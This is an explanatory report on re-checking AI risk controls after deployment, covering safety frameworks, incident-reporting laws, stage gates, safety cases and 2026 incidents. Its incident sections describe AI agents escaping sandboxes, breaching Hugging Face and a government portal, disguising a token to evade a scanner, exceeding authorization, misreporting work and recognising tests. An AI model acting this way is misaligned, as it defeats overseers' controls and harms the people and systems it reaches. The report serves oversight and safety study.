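Google DeepMind requires a safety case review before the external launch of a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level. It has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI-research capabilities, since such a model could do damage without being released to the public. In April 2026 it also added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to identify less extreme risks sooner. Flynn and colleagues don't give a deadline for repeating a review after launch.

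### How the companies' promises scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, tested how firm such promises are by scoring 12 companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

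Companies scored especially low on learning about new risks. One criterion was whether a company had a process for finding kinds of risk it hadn't already listed, for example through open-ended red teaming, and every company scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of them described a process for finding new kinds of risk. No company scored above 10% for using red-team findings to update its risk models.

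In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Meta scores 21% overall, just ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%, partly because it makes more detailed promises about monitoring after deployment. The paper contrasts these with Google DeepMind's looser wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also counts evidence from outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The ranking therefore depends on whether the assessor counts only written promises or also wider safety work.

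A company could reasonably object that it does more than it promises. For instance, OpenAI would get no credit for searching ChatGPT conversations for unknown failures unless its framework committed it to doing so. The SaferAI researchers accept that a company with a low score may have good internal practices, but they point out that one with a high score may break its promises. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

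Some companies defend leaving risks out. Cohere's framework, for example, excludes the risk of AI systems acting or copying themselves autonomously because it considers research on the likelihood of this immature. That may justify not quantifying the risk, but it is a weak reason not to look for new evidence, since surprises are most likely in an immature field.

The scores are also partly out of date. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before Risk Reports existed, and finished before Google DeepMind's April 2026 update.

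### Legal duties in force and to come

Laws now require companies to keep some of these promises. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic and OpenAI address legal requirements in separate documents, so their main safety policies don't cover everything they have to do.

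California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and the reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework. A commitment is hard to violate if it says only that the company "may" review a model.

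In the EU, duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter comes closest to a full set of re-assessment triggers. A developer that signs must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Examples of such grounds include new tools, material changes in use, serious incidents, near misses and better test methods. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

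The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, do not yet apply. Article 9 will require providers to manage risk throughout a system's life, with regular reviews. Article 72 will require them to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, and Article 9 will require them to consider any new risks the data reveal. Under Article 73, a provider that has reported a serious incident will have to investigate without delay and assess the risk. It will also have to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

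The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 concern the same high-risk systems, so in practice they depend on the same dates. The hospital's letter assistant would come under these rules only if it counted as high-risk, for example as part of certain medical devices.

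From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large frontier developers to publish their safety measures, and it will give them less time than California does to report most incidents.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
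| EU code of practice, safety chapter | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

These are deadlines for telling the authorities. A developer could meet them all and still take months to finish its re-assessment, so it also needs an internal deadline for that.

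## Checking controls again during operation

The residual risk in a log entry is estimated on the assumption that the controls are working. A control that worked in the trial can weaken later without anyone deciding to change it, so a re-assessment has to test the controls as well as the hazard.

### Why a control that passed can fail later

The hospital's planned allergy software relies on the allergy list in each patient's record being complete. If nurses start typing allergies into the free-text notes because a new form is slow, the software will pass letters that leave those allergies out, even though it still works as it did in testing.

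People are less predictable than software. In the earlier example, the hospital's doctors went from catching four in five dangerous errors to catching two in five, although the model hadn't changed. Reviewers can also introduce errors. A pathologist changed a correct cancer diagnosis after Paige highlighted the wrong spot, and a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that there was no school bus with active signals. These two incidents are single cases, so they don't show how often human review goes wrong.

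Reviewers can also run out of time. Suppose a doctor has two hours a day to check 40 letters, or three minutes for each. If more wards join and the number of letters rises to 120, the doctor has only one minute for each. Every letter is still signed, so a log that records only signatures will not show that the checks got shorter. The researchers from outside OpenAI who investigated the Hugging Face break-in also had too much to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

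A model update can change what a control has to catch. Suppose the old model left the allergy line blank when it missed an allergy, while the new one writes "no known allergies". The new model may make this mistake less often, but a doctor is more likely to notice a blank line than a false entry. AI laboratories face a similar problem because they monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has warned that this monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. OpenAI therefore tests how easy each model is to monitor, both during training and before deployment.

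Two controls may also share a weakness, like the factory vehicle's main AI and its fault detector, and testing each control separately wouldn't reveal it. Suppose the model omits 100 allergies, of which the doctors miss 20 and the software misses 10. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, about two omissions would get past both. But the software misses allergies recorded only in the notes, which are also the hardest for a doctor to find. If the doctors miss six of those ten, six omissions get through, three times as many as the hospital expected.

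### Linking each control to a measurement

A log entry for each control can record the assumption it depends on, how to measure whether that assumption still holds, a limit for the measurement, and what happens when a result passes the limit. The figures below are invented.

| Control | Assumption | Measure | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor checks each draft | Doctors catch four dangerous errors in five | 20 drafts a month with planted errors | Seven or more missed | Add no wards; a second doctor reads letters for high-risk patients |
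| The same check | Doctors have time to read | Typical time between opening a draft and signing it | Under two minutes in any week | Cap the number of letters per doctor |
| Software compares allergies | The allergy list is complete | 200 records a month compared with the notes | More than two allergies missing from the list | Doctors search the notes themselves until staff correct the lists |
| Staff can switch the assistant off | They know who may do it, and the switch works | An unannounced drill every three months | More than ten minutes | Repeat the drill every week until it passes |

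The hospital should choose the actions before it has any results. Otherwise, a manager who has promised the assistant to six more wards will be tempted to dismiss a month of poor results as bad luck. A missing result should count as a failed one, because staff are most likely to skip a check when they are too busy to read the drafts properly. OpenAI applies a similar principle to Control Room, its system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that if Control Room becomes unavailable, it denies every request for model output.

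Some of these measures are only proxies. A doctor can leave a draft open for three minutes while answering the phone, so a long reading time doesn't prove that anyone read the letter. But reading time is easy to collect every day, and a sudden fall is a good reason to bring forward the next test with planted errors.

### Measuring human review

A hospital can't learn what share of errors its doctors catch by counting their corrections, because it doesn't know how many errors there were. A second doctor could re-read every letter, but at 1,000 letters a week and three minutes a letter, four weeks of letters would take 200 hours to re-read and contain only about 20 dangerous errors. Missing allergies are rarer. If the model omits one from 1 draft in 4,000, collecting 20 examples would take 80 weeks.

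Spot checks with known errors are much faster. With 20 planted errors a month and a limit of seven misses, the chance of reaching the limit depends on how many errors the doctors really catch:

| Share of errors that doctors catch | Chance of seven or more misses in 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 9% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 40% | More than 99% |

The hospital would therefore have about one false alarm a year. It would usually detect a fall to 60% within a month or two.

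The test can overstate how well the doctors catch errors. Twenty planted errors a month would roughly double the number of dangerous errors the doctors see, and people who find mistakes regularly have more reason to keep looking. If the hospital stopped planting errors after a good year, it would lose the measurement and some of the doctors' vigilance. The planted errors also include only the kinds the testers thought of. A doctor might catch every impossible dose and still miss a false "no known allergies" in the new model's output. The hospital should therefore update the planted errors whenever it changes the model or finds a new kind of mistake.

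When the doctors fail the test, telling them to be more careful is the easiest response, but it is probably the least effective. The hospital would do better to give them fewer letters to check, or to show the recorded allergies next to the draft so that a missing one is easier to see.

### Risk indicators and control indicators

Campos and colleagues set out a more formal way to link risks and controls in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. It then chooses two kinds of measurement:

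- A **key risk indicator (KRI)** is a measurable signal that stands in for the risk, such as a model's performance on specific tasks.
- A **key control indicator (KCI)** is a measurable signal of how well the safeguards work, such as their success rate.

Each key risk indicator (KRI) threshold is paired with a key control indicator (KCI) threshold. If the model reaches the KRI threshold, the safeguards must reach the matching KCI threshold. Once the developer sets any two of the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold, those two determine the third.

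Suppose a group of hospitals sends 100,000 letters a year and will tolerate an average of no more than five uncaught missing allergies. The KRI is r, the share of drafts that omit an allergy. The KCI is c, the share of those omissions that the checks catch. With N letters, an average of N × r × (1 − c) omissions get through. To keep this number within the tolerance T, the group needs

c ≥ 1 − T / (N × r).

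| Drafts that omit an allergy | Share the checks must catch, 100,000 letters a year | Share the checks must catch, 200,000 letters a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,000 | 60% | 80% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 80% | 90% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 97.5% |

For 100,000 letters, the group might require the checks to catch at least 90% of omissions if the model omits an allergy from at least 1 in 4,000 drafts. This pair of thresholds would keep the group within its tolerance until the omission rate passes 1 in 2,000, when the group would need a stricter pair. Doctors who catch 80% of omissions would fall short of the 90% requirement, so the group would also need the software comparison.

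The last column gives the requirements if the number of letters doubles. Because the tolerance applies to a whole year, a control needs a new threshold at each release stage, even if the control has not changed.

The threshold also needs a margin for measurement error. If the checks catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%. The group could combine several months of results to narrow that range, provided the model and the staff stayed the same.

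*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* says that developers who can't reach the required KCI threshold must pause development until they can. It adds that few safeguards exist for the most serious AI risks. Developers often have to treat the existing safeguards as fixed and reduce risk by limiting what the model can do.

Setting a KRI threshold is much harder for such risks than for missing allergies. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts. For example, the experts might judge which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by 10 percentage points. The answer is still an opinion, but it gives critics a specific claim to dispute. Campos and colleagues also want an independent audit function inside the company to challenge such judgements, because a manager who wants to release a model has an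 interest in choosing the easier threshold.

### OpenAI's controls after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 with reduced safeguards, and relied on an isolated environment to contain its agents. The breach showed that the environment did not contain them, but there had been earlier evidence of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had observed unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the breach. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance of the agents' activity, and the tests resumed.

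A log entry that linked the isolation to an assumption and a named owner might have helped, because even one case of unauthorised access would have exceeded any sensible limit. This is easier to say in hindsight. The entry would have worked only if the team that saw the access knew about the assumption and whom to tell.

Monitoring didn't compensate for the failed isolation. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the tests in which the incident began had no active monitors for misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI defines as behaviour that gets around restrictions or pursues goals beyond what people would reasonably expect. OpenAI had good monitoring results elsewhere. On 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the breach, it reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it had restored employees' access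 to its long-running model several weeks earlier. The two statements don't conflict, because the report on safeguards covered only internal use, but they show that a control's record in one setting is little evidence of how it will perform in another.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused research workloads in which frontier models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. The company built a more limited way to run code and assessed individual workloads before allowing them to resume. By 18 August, a significant number were still waiting for a more secure environment. Assessing each workload separately is slower than approving one repair for all of them, but two workloads can depend on different parts of the same control.

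OpenAI also aimed for its monitoring to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If an alert suggested that a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The requirement covered all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

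These rules look like one of Campos and colleagues' pairs, with the model's capability as the risk indicator and the response time as the control indicator. But they come without a stated risk tolerance, so an outsider can't tell whether 30 minutes is fast enough.

### Replaying the incident

On 29 October, OpenAI reported a replay of the agents' recorded behaviour with its expanded monitoring switched on. By the company's figures, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that this was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the real incident. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

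Passing the replay is useful mainly as a minimum standard, because a monitor that missed the one serious incident its designers had studied for months would be hard to defend. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that the expanded system would catch something unfamiliar.

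OpenAI's earlier replay had similar limits. Before restoring access to the long-running model, the company replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It acknowledged that the model might not repeat the same action when replayed, partly because its behaviour is random and partly because the reconstructed environment was imperfect.

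OpenAI has another way to look for blind spots. Its monitoring starts with an inexpensive screening stage, which passes anything suspicious to a more thorough reviewer. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the unflagged activity. If the reviewer found three real problems in that sample, there would probably be about 60 in all the unflagged activity. The sample can reveal problems that the first stage misses, but only if the reviewer recognises them. The hospital could do the same by having a pharmacist re-check a random sample of the letters that its software had passed.

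### The September incident

The model that got past OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September contacted an outside chatbot. The safety case for the training had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held in this case because the monitoring raised an alert. All times below are as OpenAI reported them.

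| Step | Target set in August | What happened in September |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring raises an alert | Within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing | Within about 15 minutes of the model reaching the outside service |
| A person starts to review it | None reported | 3 minutes later |
| The run stops | A pause, unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | About two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert |

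The problem was detected quickly, but the run was slow to stop. It should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, there was confusion about whether anyone should stop it. If the August rule covered this run, as its wording suggests, the response took about five times as long as OpenAI allowed. A two-and-a-half-hour delay would still have left plenty of time in the July incident, given 30 hours' warning, but it might not in an incident that unfolds faster.

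A response time also covers only detected incidents. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's later review found other cases of agents reaching outside services in a similar way, and that the monitoring hadn't rated all of them as severely as expected. Some alert assessments had also treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it hadn't reached the outside service, when it had. So the second assumption in the safety case was only partly right, and the 15-minute figure can't be used as an average for all such cases.

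Older incidents took much longer to find. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services. OpenAI identified this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and revised its procedures for intervening. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), OpenAI ended its 11-day halt in training on 1 October, after completing its investigation and upgrades. It chose not to resume training the model involved.

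In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which should prevent a repeat of the failed automatic stop. The 35-second limit starts only when a person or monitoring system gives the instruction to stop, so Control Room can't shorten an argument about whether to give it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Staff who keep stopping expensive training runs because of false alerts will become reluctant to stop the next one, like nurses who hear too many sepsis alarms.

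### What the outside assessors will examine

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their tasks:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
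| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed | A second, broader assessment of monitoring depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
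| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

The assessments had just begun, and ITPro described the reports as still to come. The proposed METR assessment would test the monitoring most directly. Apollo's work is also relevant because one of the four claims it will assess is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards.

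OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

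Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This matters for checking controls because employees may reveal problems that test results don't show. Before the July breach, one team knew about the warning signs, but the leaders of another didn't understand them. An assessor is more likely to discover that kind of gap in a casual conversation than in test results. Two meaningful protections give readers some idea of what a report leaves out. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

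Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what it covers. The objection to the word "independent" is reasonable, though an assessor with limited access can still find faults that the company missed. Zvi objects more specifically that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor who tested only the monitoring would have missed the slow stop in September.

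## Deciding to widen, hold or withdraw a release

At the end of a release stage, a team has a hazard log, trial results and recent tests of its controls. In a review called the stage gate, someone uses this evidence to decide whether to give more people access to the system. This decision usually needs more than two options, because a system can be safe for its current users but not ready for new ones.

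### What happens at a stage gate

Suppose the hospital has finished trying its letter assistant on one ward and wants to offer it to all of them. The reviewers need evidence about the next stage as well as the last one, including how many allergies the assistant is expected to omit in 10,000 letters, the latest results from tests with planted errors, the hazards still open in the log, and anything the new wards do differently. They can then choose from at least five outcomes.

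| Outcome | What the hospital does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | Offers the assistant to every ward | The evidence covers the new wards and the remaining risk is within the limit |
| Widen with limits | Adds two wards, and excludes patients with severe allergies | The evidence is good for some patients but not for others |
| Hold | Keeps the assistant on the first ward | Present use looks safe, but evidence about the next stage is missing |
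| Roll back | Returns to the previous version of the model | An update caused the problem and the old version still works |
| Withdraw | Switches the assistant off | The harm could be severe and no available version avoids it |

Developers who put a release on hold should say what evidence would end the hold. Otherwise it may end just because people have lost patience. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. The condition was reasonable, but OpenAI didn't say how good the results had to be.

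OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each of the three stages in its November 2026 policy statement, and considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The same model may therefore pass the review at one stage but not at the next.

Each stage also needs different evidence. During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they should be isolated from. If they fail, that is good evidence that it is safe to keep a model in the sandbox, but much weaker evidence that it is safe to give the model to employees, who will connect it to the internet themselves.

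The most dangerous models need safeguards while they are still being developed. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The November statement says OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders. An outsider can't tell from this wording which decisions the group reviews.

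### What a safety case adds

In November, OpenAI also described safety cases as part of its process. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that following design rules didn't encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system.

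A safety case has four parts. For the hospital's letter assistant, they might be:

- **Scope.** The case covers one version of the model and 10,000 letters across every ward. A doctor and the allergy software check each letter.
- **Objective.** No more than 1 letter in 200,000 goes out without a recorded allergy.
- **Argument.** The model omits an allergy from 1 draft in 4,000. Doctors miss one omission in five and the software misses one in ten, so the combined rate is 1 in 200,000.
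- **Evidence.** The hospital has tested the model on old records, the doctors with planted errors and the software with known omissions.

The numbers meet the objective exactly, but the argument holds only if the doctors and the software mostly miss different allergies. In the earlier example, the doctors missed six of the ten omissions that got past the software. If the same is true here, 6 in every 100 omissions will get past both checks, and the real rate will be about 1 in 67,000, three times the limit, even though every test result is correct. A reviewer is more likely to notice this when the argument is written out than when the three results are in separate reports.

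Buhl and colleagues also sketch a case that a frontier model's risk of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million per year. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. The sketch therefore relies on an "inability argument", in which the developer uses capability tests to argue that the model couldn't cause the event even if it tried. The argument allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model. Once real improvements exceed this allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case.

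An inability argument stops working once a model can do the harm. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

The four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI resemble an argument of this kind. According to Zvi, they are that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about internal use depends heavily on the one about detection, because finding no attempts would be very weak evidence if monitors couldn't recognise one.

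Another advantage of a safety case is that reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so a gap in the evidence counts against release. With a checklist, a gap can go unnoticed, because a team may tick every box without considering a hazard that isn't listed.

A safety case can create false confidence. Good cases are hard to write and review, and the people writing one usually work for the company that wants to launch. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A company can reduce the problem by giving someone other than the writers the time and authority to look for flaws in the argument.

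### Four decisions in 2026

Four cases from 2026 show how differently companies make and explain these decisions.

| Model | Hazard | Stage when it was found | Decision | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | It worked around restrictions to finish its tasks | Limited internal use | Paused, then restored to limited internal use with new safeguards | Detailed examples, but no failure rates |
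| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Fable | Possible use in cyberattacks | Before Mythos Preview's limited launch | Mythos Preview restricted; Fable released, then suspended on government orders | Warnings about cyber risks, some of which outsiders confirmed |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | It didn't reliably stay within its authority or report accurately on its work | Internal tests | Withheld | A short explanation from a senior employee |
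| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Possible use by hackers | Before general release | Limited to vetted users, then opened to paying customers two weeks later | A 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report |

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI trained this model to work on difficult problems for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI asked it to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model and to post the results only on Slack. The benchmark's own instructions called for a submission to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had stopped trying when they couldn't get out of the sandbox.

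In another task, a scanner stopped the model from using an authentication token it had included in its code. The model split the token into two disguised fragments, which the code put back together when it ran. OpenAI concluded it had to monitor the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access, wrote tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the alert was false. This is practical because the user understands the task. But the user also wants the task finished, so someone else should probably check a sample of these decisions.

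OpenAI published three of the incidents that the new safeguards missed in its replay and that it judged to be low-severity. In one, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. A reader might reasonably consider this more serious than OpenAI did, and can make that judgment only because OpenAI published enough detail.

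But the disclosure was late. Transformer reports that OpenAI made the GitHub incident public at least 10 weeks after it happened, and that two months before doing so, the company had celebrated the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning the misbehaviour.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable

Anthropic began a limited launch of Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. It emphasised the cybersecurity risks and said it would release the model in phases. At the end of September, only a few trusted organisations had access, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

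Fable was the first model of the same class that Anthropic released to the public. The US government then forced the company to take it offline. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Anthropic had been working with the government to find security flaws in Fable, and that officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced the release. The Standard describes the June suspension as brief and says it also covered public access to Mythos.

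The Decoder names Anthropic's poor relations with the Pentagon as one likely factor in the decision. If so, the decision depended partly on something other than the model's hazards, and another company couldn't learn from it which evidence would have kept Fable available.

The release of GPT-5.6 faced a similar obstacle later in June, when the government approved its early users one customer at a time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". Altman had an obvious commercial interest in needing fewer approvals, but he had a point about predictability. A government review can correct for a company's bias in favour of its own product, but to do so consistently it needs published criteria and someone who can explain why a model failed.

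### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. Jain described a trade-off with laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to this than earlier models.

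A model that stops at the first obstacle is safe but frustrating, but training it to persist may also teach it to get past obstacles that people put there deliberately. The long-horizon model had shown the same pattern. Exceeding instructions and misreporting the work are more dangerous together, because a user who receives an inaccurate account may not realise that the model went beyond its instructions.

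Outside experts welcomed the decision but wanted more information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and pointed out that the published information didn't establish how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined "scope" or "authorisation".

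Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. OpenAI, however, found that improving the long-horizon model's performance on tests based on real incidents made it safer in use, though it gave no figures. A developer could satisfy both sides by training on some of the incidents and saving the rest for the final check.

In its statement of 18 November, OpenAI still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back. Employees may have access to a model even when the public doesn't, so a decision to withhold one should also specify what internal use may continue.

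### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts and other selected testers. It also gave the US government early access. Limiting a model to defenders gives them time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use it. According to The Standard, Google said early testers had already found a flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals around the world.

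The head start was short, because on 13 October *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a Pro or Ultra subscription, and free users still had to wait (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). Charging for access limits the number of users and leaves a billing record, but it doesn't establish that a customer is trustworthy.

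Google had announced in advance which customers would get access next. That helps people plan, but it makes it harder to tell whether the testers' findings determined the date. Two weeks is long enough to find an obvious fault but much too short to observe harms that develop over months. If Google published what the testers found and what it changed as a result, outsiders could judge whether it had held a real review or followed a timetable.

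Google published far more about Argon's safety than OpenAI did about GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers Argon's safeguards, monitoring after launch, tests for dangerous capabilities and external testing. It also examines whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed on them.

Zvi, in a review also called *Gemini 4 Argon*, praised the length of the report but found many of its scores impossible to interpret. He also accused Google of switching between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. More important for the release decision, he observed that Google couldn't rule out that Argon had reached various capability thresholds, and that Argon was much more likely than its predecessor to recognise a test. He found mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. If a model does behave better when it recognises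 a test, a longer report based on the same tests won't solve the problem.

A company has good reason to publish evidence that a model it wants to launch is safe, but less reason to publish a long report on one it has withheld. Yet the evidence behind a decision to withhold may be more useful to other developers, since they could be training a model with the same fault.

### Planning a reversal

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was the first full proposal for how to respond when a frontier model turns out to be dangerous after release. It adapts incident response from fields such as cybersecurity, where a team prepares in advance, monitors for problems, responds to them and then reviews what happened. It covers only models that a developer serves from its own machines, not open-weight models.

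A developer has many choices short of shutting a model down. It can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a feature or prohibit a type of use. For example, if a hospital's AI assistant starts sending letters to the wrong practice, the hospital can turn off automatic sending and let doctors keep using the drafts. This contains the hazard within minutes and leaves time to investigate.

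O'Brien, Ee and Williams also recommend that developers establish in advance that customers must allow these restrictions. Otherwise, a developer that has promised uninterrupted service may hesitate to act because doing so could break a contract.

#### Keeping a version to go back to

A rollback requires an older version that still works. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, restoring the previous version took about 24 hours, even though the company still had it. The old version also has to work with the current software around it. Suppose the hospital has rewritten its allergy check to look for the words "no known allergies", which only the new model writes. If the hospital then restores the old model, which leaves the allergy line blank, the check may pass letters that it should stop.

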